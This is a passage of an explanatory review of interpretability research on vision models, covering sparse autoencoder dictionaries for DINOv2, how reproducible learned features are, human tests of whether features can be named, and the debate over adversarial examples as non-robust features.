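Fel, Wang and colleagues built a far larger dictionary for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 produces a list of 768 numbers for each of an image's 256 patches, plus five lists that belong to no patch. The dictionary has 32,000 directions, about 42 per dimension. Its autoencoder uses batch top-k with k = 8, so it represents each list with an average of eight directions and their strengths.

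The usual measure of success is the share of variance reconstructed:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

For this dictionary R² is above 88%. Almost none of the directions line up with a single neuron.

Because simple readouts of DINOv2's activations are weighted sums, one can calculate what each direction contributes to a task. If w is the list of weights for some output, then

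average contribution of feature i = (average strength of i) × (dᵢ · w)

Fel, Wang and colleagues compared the directions used to classify images, outline objects and estimate depth. The tasks relied on largely different directions, and classification used the widest range. The hundred most important directions for a task were also more similar to each other than a hundred chosen at random.

The geometry of the dictionary's directions did not fit the simple picture of superposition very well. If a network packed in features as efficiently as possible, their directions should spread out. This dictionary's directions started out random, but became more crowded during training and formed tight clusters. Three directions were active across the whole dataset, marking whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom, so the code is not sparse throughout. Directions that were often active together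 were only slightly more likely to be similar (a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation). Some directions formed nearly opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts.

### What sparsity does to a dictionary

Some of this may come from dictionary learning rather than from DINOv2. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) worked out which features an ideal dictionary can contain, regardless of the data, when activity is penalized. One result is that no feature in such a dictionary can be active only when some other feature is active.

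A penalty on the sum of feature strengths can keep a dictionary from learning separate directions for a category and a subcategory, even when the network uses both. Suppose a network has a unit-length direction for birds and adds another, at right angles to it, for sparrows. A sparrow then produces the sum of the two, which has length √2. A dictionary with both directions describes the sparrow with strengths 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single direction for "bird plus sparrow" reconstructs it equally well with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors a dictionary with one entry for sparrows and another for birds that is inactive on sparrows. An auditor who treated the bird entry as a detector for all birds would miss every sparrow, even though the network has a direction for birds.

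Opposite pairs arise for a similar reason. Strengths in these dictionaries cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative along one axis needs two entries, d and −d. Fel, Wang and colleagues also read their pairs as two ends of one axis. Dorrell attributes the number of entries to the method, even where the axis itself is present in the network.

Dorrell also showed that as a dictionary gets wider, its categories keep getting finer, until in the limit every distinct direction in the data has its own entry. No dictionary size is therefore a natural one at which to count the features. The analysis covers dictionary learning that penalizes activity, so it applies only by analogy to the DINOv2 dictionary, which uses a batch top-k rule instead. A practical finding that transfers more easily is that real dictionaries passed Dorrell's tests on the data they had learned from,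 but failed increasingly as the test data became less similar.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a dictionary lists the network's own features, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder weights or by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

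In a dictionary of about 32,000 features on a small model, 42% of features were shared between training runs, compared with 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Training more dictionaries reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so any single run misses features that a person would find informative. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

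Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries of 2,000 directions on DINOv2 and found an average similarity of only 0.54 between matched directions from different runs. Their remedy limits where a direction can lie. They first sorted the activations into 32,000 clusters and recorded the centre of each. Every direction must then be a weighted average of those centres, plus a small correction:

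D = W C + Λ

The rows of D are the directions, C holds the centres, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1. Λ is the correction, whose size has a fixed limit. This limit keeps every direction close to a blend of real activations, whereas an unlimited correction could move a direction towards activations that no real image produces.

A dictionary can be stable and still wrong, so the researchers also ran two tests with known answers. The first used image classifiers, whose last layer has one list of weights per class. Each list is a direction the network certainly uses, so the researchers looked for the dictionary entry closest to it. In the second, they made collages of four objects from a set of nine to twenty and checked whether each object had its own dictionary entry.

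| Test | Ordinary top-k | Archetypal, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed (DINOv2) | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Average similarity between runs (DINOv2) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Average similarity to class directions (a vision transformer, 32,000 entries) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on collages (DINOv2) | 81% | 94% |

On the collages, answering "absent" every time would be right 56% of the time with nine possible objects and 80% with twenty, so 81% is a poor score and 94% a fairly good one. Even the better method is far from matching the class directions perfectly.

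I would be somewhat cautious about the 0.93. -

The published pseudocode starts the first direction at the first cluster centre, the second at the second, and so on. Runs that use the same list of centres therefore start from the same dictionary, which may explain some of the agreement between them. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar doubt about dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, because those dictionaries had all started from the same random point. Fel, Wang and colleagues used the archetypal constraint for their 32,000 directions, so the doubt also applies to the stability of their dictionary.

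### Do the unstable features matter?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the differences between runs are less serious than they look. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independent run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns.

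As a group, though, the unstable features captured some structure that was consistent between runs. Suppose a network stores the angle of an edge as a point on a circle, with all angles equally common. One run might describe the circle with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. The two sets have no direction in common, but they span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues report this kind of agreement between runs, and reproduced it in synthetic data where they knew the true features.

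Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that real features exist. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that the directions are different enough to tell apart, and that the data contain a rich variety of combinations. They then prove that no other list describes the activations as efficiently, and that any shorter list must use at least 2K directions for some activation. To illustrate with the toy example, the two neurons are a shorter list than the three features if we allow negative amounts, but describing d₂ takes both neurons instead of one direction.

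The theory also predicts that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will contain the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will keep them. In two models that turn text into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary tested, up to 131,000 features. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the features active most often were the ones all nine runs shared. It is harder to reconcile with Dorrell's ever-finer categories. Peng and colleagues saw broad features disappear as dictionaries grew, but some came back at larger sizes, as their theory predicts.

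The proof depends on its first assumption, that each activation is exactly a sum of a few directions. In DINOv2, the three always-active directions and the missing 12% of variance suggest that this is at best an approximation.

### Controls with random parts

A dictionary can also reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the features the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed 71% of the variance, but plain top-k found 43% of the true directions and the other three found between 7% and 9%. Common features account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder can miss nearly all the rare ones and still reconstruct well. One of those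 three was batch top-k, the rule used in the DINOv2 dictionary, though Korznikov and colleagues did not test it with the archetypal constraint. The DINOv2 dictionary's R² of 88% is therefore weak evidence that its 32,000 directions are the ones the network learned.

Researchers trained dictionaries on a language model while holding some parts at random values. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

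| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out a known concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model's weights instead of the dictionary. In the larger models, dictionaries had similar describability scores whether the network they were trained on had random or trained weights. But features became less tied to single words in later layers only in the trained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already a sparse mixture of many things, and that a random network may simply preserve that mixture.

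The same could happen with images. Olshausen and Field found edge-like features in natural images without a neural network, so a dictionary for an untrained vision network might well contain features that people can name. The obvious control is to train such a dictionary and compare it with Gorton's or the DINOv2 dictionary, especially on whether its features get more abstract in later layers.

A comparison of two trained networks suggests that dictionaries reflect the network as well as the pictures. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP's dictionary had a feature for Brazil that responded to the flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the paving of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature in DINOv2 responded to some of the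 Brazilian pictures, but most strongly to pictures of lamps. However, this evidence consists of hand-picked examples.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a direction is to change it. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation, alter the strength of one feature, decode the result, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The steps amount to

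x′ = x + (new strength − old strength) × dᵢ

so nothing moves except along the chosen direction. The rest of the network then runs on x′, and the researchers compare its output with the original. When they altered features for bird markings, the predicted species changed as expected. In a system that labels each part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the other labels in place.

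Barez and colleagues propose checking in such experiments that removing the feature removes the concept, that activating it alone produces the concept, and that neither affects much else. A feature that passes does influence the output. It may still not be a unit the network itself uses, since the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues did as well as the trained ones at targeted editing. Many directions close to the correct one will also change the output in the intended way.

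Causal tests can also correct a feature's name. People usually name a feature after the patches where it is most active, but attention moves information around the image, so the cause may be elsewhere. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced each response in a CLIP model back to the patches that caused it. A feature they call "despair" was most active on a bare patch of floor, but the cause was spilled pills elsewhere in the image. To check their tracing, they restored patches to a blank image in order of estimated importance. The feature's activity recovered faster than when they restored the patches where it had been most active. They judged by eye that about 14% of the first 100 features in layer 22 were active in one place because of something in another. They found few such features before layer 9.

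### Regions instead of directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues suspect that searching for directions is slightly misguided. A direction has no end, so a patch's activation could in principle represent "rabbit" with unlimited strength. They propose instead that each patch's activation in DINOv2 is a blend of a few landmark points. A concept would then be a landmark or the region around it. These regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

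The idea comes partly from how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of some lists of numbers, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1, so its output always lies among them. The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads. With invented numbers, a patch might be

x = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 fox) + (0.5 left + 0.5 centre)

The first bracket is a blend of animals and the second is a blend of positions. The set of all such sums is a Minkowski sum, so the researchers named their proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

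They call their evidence preliminary. Using ten landmarks per image, they reconstructed the image's patches with less error than the sparse autoencoder did. That is impressive given how strict the blending rule is, although it is easier to fit landmarks to one image than to fit a single dictionary to all of them. The landmarks also fell into groups that were active together, as expected from the separate brackets.

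The remaining evidence is harder to interpret. Straight lines between the activations of two patches soon left the area where real activations lie, while paths that hopped between neighbouring activations stayed close to it. Under the hypothesis, activations lie in a sum of convex regions, which is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points should stay inside. The hypothesis does not clearly predict the result, but it is compatible with it, because different images may use different sets of landmarks and real activations need not fill the whole region.

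If a feature is a direction, pushing an activation further along it should keep strengthening the concept, whereas if it is a landmark, the effect should peak when the activation reaches it and fade as the activation moves past. Fel, Wang and colleagues point out that edits to features often do stop working, or backfire, when researchers push them too far.

The hypothesis of Fel, Wang and colleagues would also make the network's concepts harder to recover. They prove that the set of activations in one layer generally does not determine which regions were added to produce it. For example, the line from 0 to 3 is the sum of a line from 0 to 1 and a line from 0 to 2, but also of two lines from 0 to 1.5, so the pair cannot be identified from the total alone. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues is consistent with this because it assumes sparse sums of directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues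 suggest also looking at attention weights and earlier layers, which record how the network built each activation.

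## Which learned features can people not easily name?

Anyone who wants to check a network has to find out what each of its features responds to, whether those features are directions or regions. Schubert and colleagues studied fifteen neurons closely, but a dictionary can hold 32,000 features, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to tell which features people can name or understand.

### Matching neurons to a list

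Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, described an automatic way to label neurons. They merged several collections of images in which people had marked what each part of the image shows. The merged dataset, Broden, covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

For each neuron, the program finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The positions above that level are the neuron's regions. The program compares them with the regions people marked for each concept:

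overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Suppose a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels in total, people marked 300 pixels as "lamp", and 80 pixels belong to both. The overlap is 80 / (100 + 300 − 80), or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04.

That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because common concepts get low scores even when a neuron responds only to them. If sky covers 10% of all pixels, a neuron whose regions cover 0.5% of pixels, all of them sky, can score only about 0.005 / 0.10, or 0.05. Still, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that few neurons pass 0.04 even in ResNet, the network that did best on this measure. It also notes that a match does not show whether the network uses the neuron for that concept.

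A neuron that matches no concept on Network Dissection's list may have no meaning to people, or its concept may be missing from the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this, and their check with human raters suggests that the concept was often missing. They used an AlexNet trained on scenes, whose neurons people had already described. Online workers looked at the image regions that most activated each neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the first layer, one group accepted the human description for 57 of 96 neurons. For those 57, a second group accepted the human description 82% of the time but Network Dissection's label only 37% of the time. In the fifth layer, where many neurons respond to objects, the second group accepted the human description 91% of the time and Network Dissection's label 71% of the time.

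High-low frequency detectors would probably fail this test too. Broden's texture labels apply to whole images, so they don't mark where one texture meets another, and the dataset's makers removed words such as "left" and "top" from the labels. *CoSy* (2024) adds that the method can assign only one concept to each neuron, which doesn't suit neurons that respond to several.

Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them, chosen to preserve all the information. The number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. Most directions in that layer, meaning combinations of its neurons, therefore match nothing on the list. Because anyone can produce as many nameless directions as they like, a nameless direction matters only if the network uses it.

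Later methods replaced the marked regions with CLIP. As Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues explain in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), CLIP-Dissect labels each neuron with the concept from a large vocabulary that CLIP scores as closest. A larger vocabulary helps, but the method still can't assign a concept that isn't in it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that these methods work poorly for subtle concepts that CLIP cannot represent. Always choosing the closest word is also risky, because a poor match produces a label that looks just like a good one.

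### Asking people what they see

*Residual replacement model* used hand-written descriptions instead of a list. The researchers trained dictionaries on the layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a third vision transformer trained on labelled images. They described 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, by looking at the patches and images that most activated each one, and they checked one another's descriptions.

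They also compared dictionary features with neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 sets of pictures at random, some for features and some for neurons, and rated each set without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. "Yes, interpretable" scored 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0. People who study networks may see patterns that others don't, so 16 students with no expertise also rated sets of pictures. Both groups gave dictionary features higher average scores than neurons in every layer.

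Features in the middle layers were the hardest to name. Early-layer features tend to be small and concrete, such as one for L-shaped corners that responds only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Many late-layer features respond to objects. The researchers needed real effort to work out some of the features in between, such as one for the narrow space between two objects and one for vanishing points, where receding lines meet. But some features well before the final layers are easy to describe, including one for the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

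These ratings record whether people think they see a pattern, and people can be wrong. For example, Stevens and colleagues first matched one DINOv2 feature to Brazil, but it responded more strongly to lamps. Asking people to make a prediction is a better test.

### Predicting a neuron's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed such a test for InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). A participant sees up to nine images that strongly activate a neuron and up to nine that activate it least. The participant then picks which of two new photographs they think activates the neuron more. Guessing would be right half the time.

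People chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualizations, and they were faster and more confident with photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Neurons that researchers had picked out as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that visualizations may help less because the network processes them differently from photographs.

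These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were also from the extremes of the neuron's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this version to test 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on larger networks or on networks trained on more data, and they did slightly worse on the newest architectures than on InceptionV1.

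For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task a little harder. They kept the same examples but took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's responses instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualizations. Doing well on a neuron in the easier version did not reliably mean doing well on it in the harder one. So people who can recognize the images that activate a neuron most strongly may know little about what activates it moderately.

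Colin and colleagues demonstrated another problem with the easy version in a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which should reveal almost nothing about it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could presumably use the weakest images to rule out one of the answers. If those images all show corn, the photograph of corn is probably wrong. ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer in the earlier study, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline from the control experiment.

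### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They trained dictionaries on six vision transformers and chose features that mattered for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. Participants saw a visualization of a feature, nine images that strongly activate it, and heatmaps marking the relevant parts. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

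The click score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the new image's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the average. For a click on an above-average pixel,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If 70% of the pixels are below average and someone clicks on a pixel that ranks above 94% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.9. A click on an average pixel scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicking would score 0.75 − m/2 on average, where m is the share of pixels below average. That is 0.4 in this example, and lower for a feature concentrated in a small spot. The scores therefore tend to understate how well people do on concentrated features.

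The researchers measured agreement by using a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists for different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the click scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, larger | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Trained on labels, smaller | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
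| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 (successor to DINOv2) | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP (similar to CLIP) | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. An auditor's confidence that he understands a feature is therefore poor evidence that he does.

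Colin and colleagues suggest that newer models may do well partly because of "superhuman" features that work for the task but make little sense to people. Across the six models, click scores rose with how concentrated the features were (a rank correlation of 0.91). The scores may therefore also reflect the limits of heatmaps, since a feature spread over half the picture is hard to convey with one, even if its meaning is simple. Six models are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but DINOv2 has at least one kind of widespread feature with a fairly simple meaning.

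### "Elsewhere" features

Fel, Wang and colleagues looked at which of the 32,000 features in their DINOv2 dictionary contributed most to recognizing each ImageNet class. For rabbits, the top few included the expected features for the animal and its parts, and one that was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. They found features like this one for foxes, cats and many other classes, and called them "Elsewhere" features.

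Such a feature looks like a background detector, but it goes quiet when someone removes the rabbit from the picture. An idealized version shows the difference. Let R be 1 if there is a rabbit anywhere in the image, and let r be 1 if the patch in question shows part of it. Then

Elsewhere = R − r

| Patch | Rabbit detector | Grass detector | "Elsewhere" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbit's ear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
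| Grass beside the rabbit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same grass, with the rabbit removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Attention lets the network's representation of a patch of grass include information about a rabbit elsewhere in the image. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that these features may help the network outline the object or separate it from its surroundings, but they did not test this.

An ordinary heatmap shows only the first two rows, where the "Elsewhere" feature and the grass detector are identical. The "Elsewhere" feature depends on the rabbit, but an engineer who saw that it mattered for "rabbit" and lit up on grass would conclude that the network recognizes rabbits by the grass around them. He might then expect the network to fail on a rabbit in snow. He would have to change the image to discover his mistake. Fel, Wang and colleagues masked parts of the picture and found that the masks that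 switched the feature off were the ones that covered the animal.

The features that Han and colleagues traced in CLIP also activated in different places from the parts of the image that caused the activation. This was true even of some features with ordinary names, such as "knight in armour" and "three".

A causal heatmap has the opposite weakness. Colin and colleagues made theirs with the same masking method, so for an "Elsewhere" feature the map would probably mark the rabbit. A participant could click on the rabbit, write "rabbit" and score well on both tasks without learning that the feature is inactive on the rabbit. A full description needs a map of where the feature is active and a map of what makes it active.

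### Borders, depth and registers

The other unfamiliar groups in DINOv2 are easier to describe. The 50 features that contribute most to outlining objects all respond along contours, whether of an animal's ears, a tower or a sea urchin's spines.

For estimating depth, Fel, Wang and colleagues took the 100 most important features and altered images to remove one kind of clue at a time. One alteration blurred away shadows, for example, and another smoothed surfaces but kept the contours. The features fell into three families according to which changes affected them:

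- Some respond to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance.
- Others respond to shadows and gradual changes in lighting.
- The third family responds to abrupt changes in the amount of fine detail, much like high-low frequency detectors.

Some DINOv2 features respond to more than one of three kinds of clue that people also use to judge depth, although nobody trained the model to estimate distance.

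DINOv2 also has features with no location in the image. Five of its lists of numbers belong to no patch. One is the class token, and the other four are registers, which its designers added for information about the image as a whole. Only one dictionary feature is exclusive to the class token, and it is active there for every image. Hundreds are exclusive to the registers. Fel, Wang and colleagues show examples of these that respond to motion blur, lighting style, light rippling through water, wide-angle distortion and artistic style.

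Photographers have words for nearly all of these features, but the features don't correspond to particular locations in the image. A heatmap over the patches is therefore blank, and a method that relies on one would miss them. Colin and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on patches, so their test could not include register features.

### Letting the model describe itself

People can't describe tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. They usually show the model the images that most activate a feature and ask what the images have in common. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, instead gave a blank white image to the image encoders of two language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They added one feature's direction to the encoder's activation at every position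 and asked the language model to describe the image. Since the image was blank, anything specific in the description should come from the added feature. Random directions, used as a control, produced much worse descriptions.

To score a description, they used an image generator to make pictures from it and checked how often those pictures activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, pictures made from steering descriptions did so 67.5% of the time. The usual method, which lays heatmaps over the images, reached 79.1%, and combining the two methods reached 83.8%.

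Steering is therefore the weaker method by itself, but it makes different mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the places where the feature was active. For more than 40% of these features, the usual method with heatmaps described an animal while steering described a background. For one feature, the usual method described "a bird on a flowering branch", while steering described a tangle of thin branches with berries. When the researchers blanked out the inactive parts of the images instead of adding heatmaps, the share fell below 8%.

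They call this contextual bias, which seems right in the case of the branches. But they judged the descriptions partly by where the feature was active, and an "Elsewhere" feature for birds would also be active on the branches. "Bird" would be a half-right description of such a feature, and "branches" would be wrong. Removing the bird from the picture would show whether the feature responds to branches or is an "Elsewhere" feature for birds.

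Searching the descriptions also turned up features for blurred backgrounds and receding perspective in Gemma 3's encoder. In an earlier study, researchers had found such features only in DINOv2 and thought they were unique to it. These are only a couple of examples, but they suggest that a feature can seem unique to one model because nobody has found it in another.

### Without a word or without a description

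The "Elsewhere" feature is active wherever the rabbit isn't, provided there is a rabbit. No ordinary word means this, but a person who has read that description can apply it to a giraffe without ever having seen the feature. People already have the abilities they need to understand "Elsewhere" once it is explained in a sentence, as they did with high-low frequency detectors before anyone named them.

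*Residual replacement model* reports that some features are difficult to describe concisely even though their strongest images show a clear pattern. People have the same difficulty with faces, which they recognize easily but describe badly. They can still learn such a feature from examples, and someone who has learned it might pass the clicking test but fail the describing test. Colin and colleagues give examples of features that people could locate but not describe accurately, and of the reverse.

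The categories in the 6,600-feature study reflect some of these differences. The images that activate a "semantic" feature share a clear idea that may not fit in one word. Those for a "miscellaneous" feature share an obvious visual likeness that fits none of the other categories. A "polysemantic" feature responds to several unrelated things, so describing it takes a list. "Uninterpretable" features are the only ones in which the annotators found no pattern, and even that label depends on the pictures they saw. An "Elsewhere" feature could look like a random collection of lawns, floors and skies if they saw only where it was active and not what caused it.

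### How common are unnameable features?

Most of the reported rates that seem to answer this question measure something else. The blind ratings are good evidence that dictionary features are clearer than neurons, but they don't show how many features are opaque. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the features are clear and half are opaque, or that raters gave every feature a "maybe".

The two-photograph test is also easy to misread. If people fully understood a share q of the neurons and guessed on the rest, their accuracy would be

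q + (1 − q) / 2

If people guess correctly half the time on neurons they don't understand, an accuracy of 80% means they are guessing on 40% of neurons, not 20%. But we can't take 40% as the share of neurons people can't name, because the test doesn't require them to name anything. People can also partly understand a neuron or rule out wrong answers without understanding it, and their accuracy drops when the photographs are less extreme.

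Ferrando and colleagues kept the best of three automatic descriptions for each feature and discarded the feature if that description scored below either of two quality thresholds. About 5,000 of 7,690 features survived. These methods failed to describe the other 35% well enough, but a person or a better method might still be able to. The 35% figure also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose and on how well other programs draw pictures and mark regions from a description. Steering descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion weights, so at least some of the failures were due to the limits of the model writing the descriptions.

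The closest thing to a direct count comes from CLIP, where Goh and colleagues could not interpret 3 of 50 sampled neurons (6%). With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The figure covers only single neurons in one kind of network, as judged by a few researchers. It also excludes the 18% of neurons that responded to several unrelated things, each easy to describe, but with no single name for the whole set.

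## Can networks use image features that people do not see, and can people learn them?

People can see most of the features described so far once someone points them out, even the ones that are hard to put into words. Adversarial examples suggest that networks also use features people can't see. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's score for a wrong class, as in feature visualization, and adjusts all the pixels to raise that score, keeping the changes too small to see. People may still see a cat while the network confidently classifies the image as a deer. An alteration made for one network often fools others trained separately, which suggests that it exploits more than a quirk in one network's weights.

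### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations work by changing features that really do predict the class. They treat any function f that turns an image x into a number as a feature. For a choice between two classes, let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. Then

f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above 0
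f is robust if it stays above 0 after the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each x

A "non-robust feature" helps to classify pictures, but small changes to a picture can make it misleading. In an invented example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. Each value is multiplied by +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and f is the total. If the signed values average 0.002 in cat pictures and −0.002 in dog pictures, f averages about +6 for cats and −6 for dogs. If f typically varies by about 3 around these averages, its sign identifies the animal about 98% of the time. But an attacker can turn a cat's +6 into −6 by changing each value by 0.004, roughly one step on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels.

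To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then altered each training picture until that network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. The changes averaged about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, so a picture labelled "deer" might still look exactly like a cat. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

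The researchers assigned the wrong classes in two ways. In one, each picture got a random class. In the other, a fixed rule replaced each class with another, so that every cat was labeled, say, a deer. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
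| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% is lower but is stronger evidence, because a network that had learned what cats visibly look like from this training set would call an ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also distinguishes the classes in untouched pictures. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that ordinary images contain non-robust features and that standard training uses them, because it reinforces any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

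### Features, bugs or copying

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of the replies published by the online journal Distill in August 2019, Gabriel Goh tested whether the altered pictures could contain visible cues. An attack that pushes a picture towards "deer" might add a faint trace of a deer's ordinary colours, and with random labels nothing else would contradict it. Goh (2019) trained a very simple classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label pictures, so visible cues explain some of the 63.3%, and possibly more than so simple a classifier could pick up. (Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet figure instead.) After training on the fixed-rule pictures, it scored only 6.8%, which is below chance, so these cues do not explain the 43.7%.

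Another worry about the result of Ilyas and colleagues is that the new network merely copied the old one. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace argued that a trained network's errors carry information about the network, and that the result of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from such errors.

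In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the description but rejected the objection. A moderately good network might have learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake can learn the same link, which will help it recognize real frogs. Copied features help on ordinary pictures only if they are predictive, and the team had claimed that they were.

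The most important qualification is that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network instead of features of the images. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still give the right answer. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the resulting network got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right. The alterations were consistent with the first network's errors, just as Wallace's labels were, but the resulting network learned nothing useful from them. Copying a network's errors therefore does not guarantee the original result.

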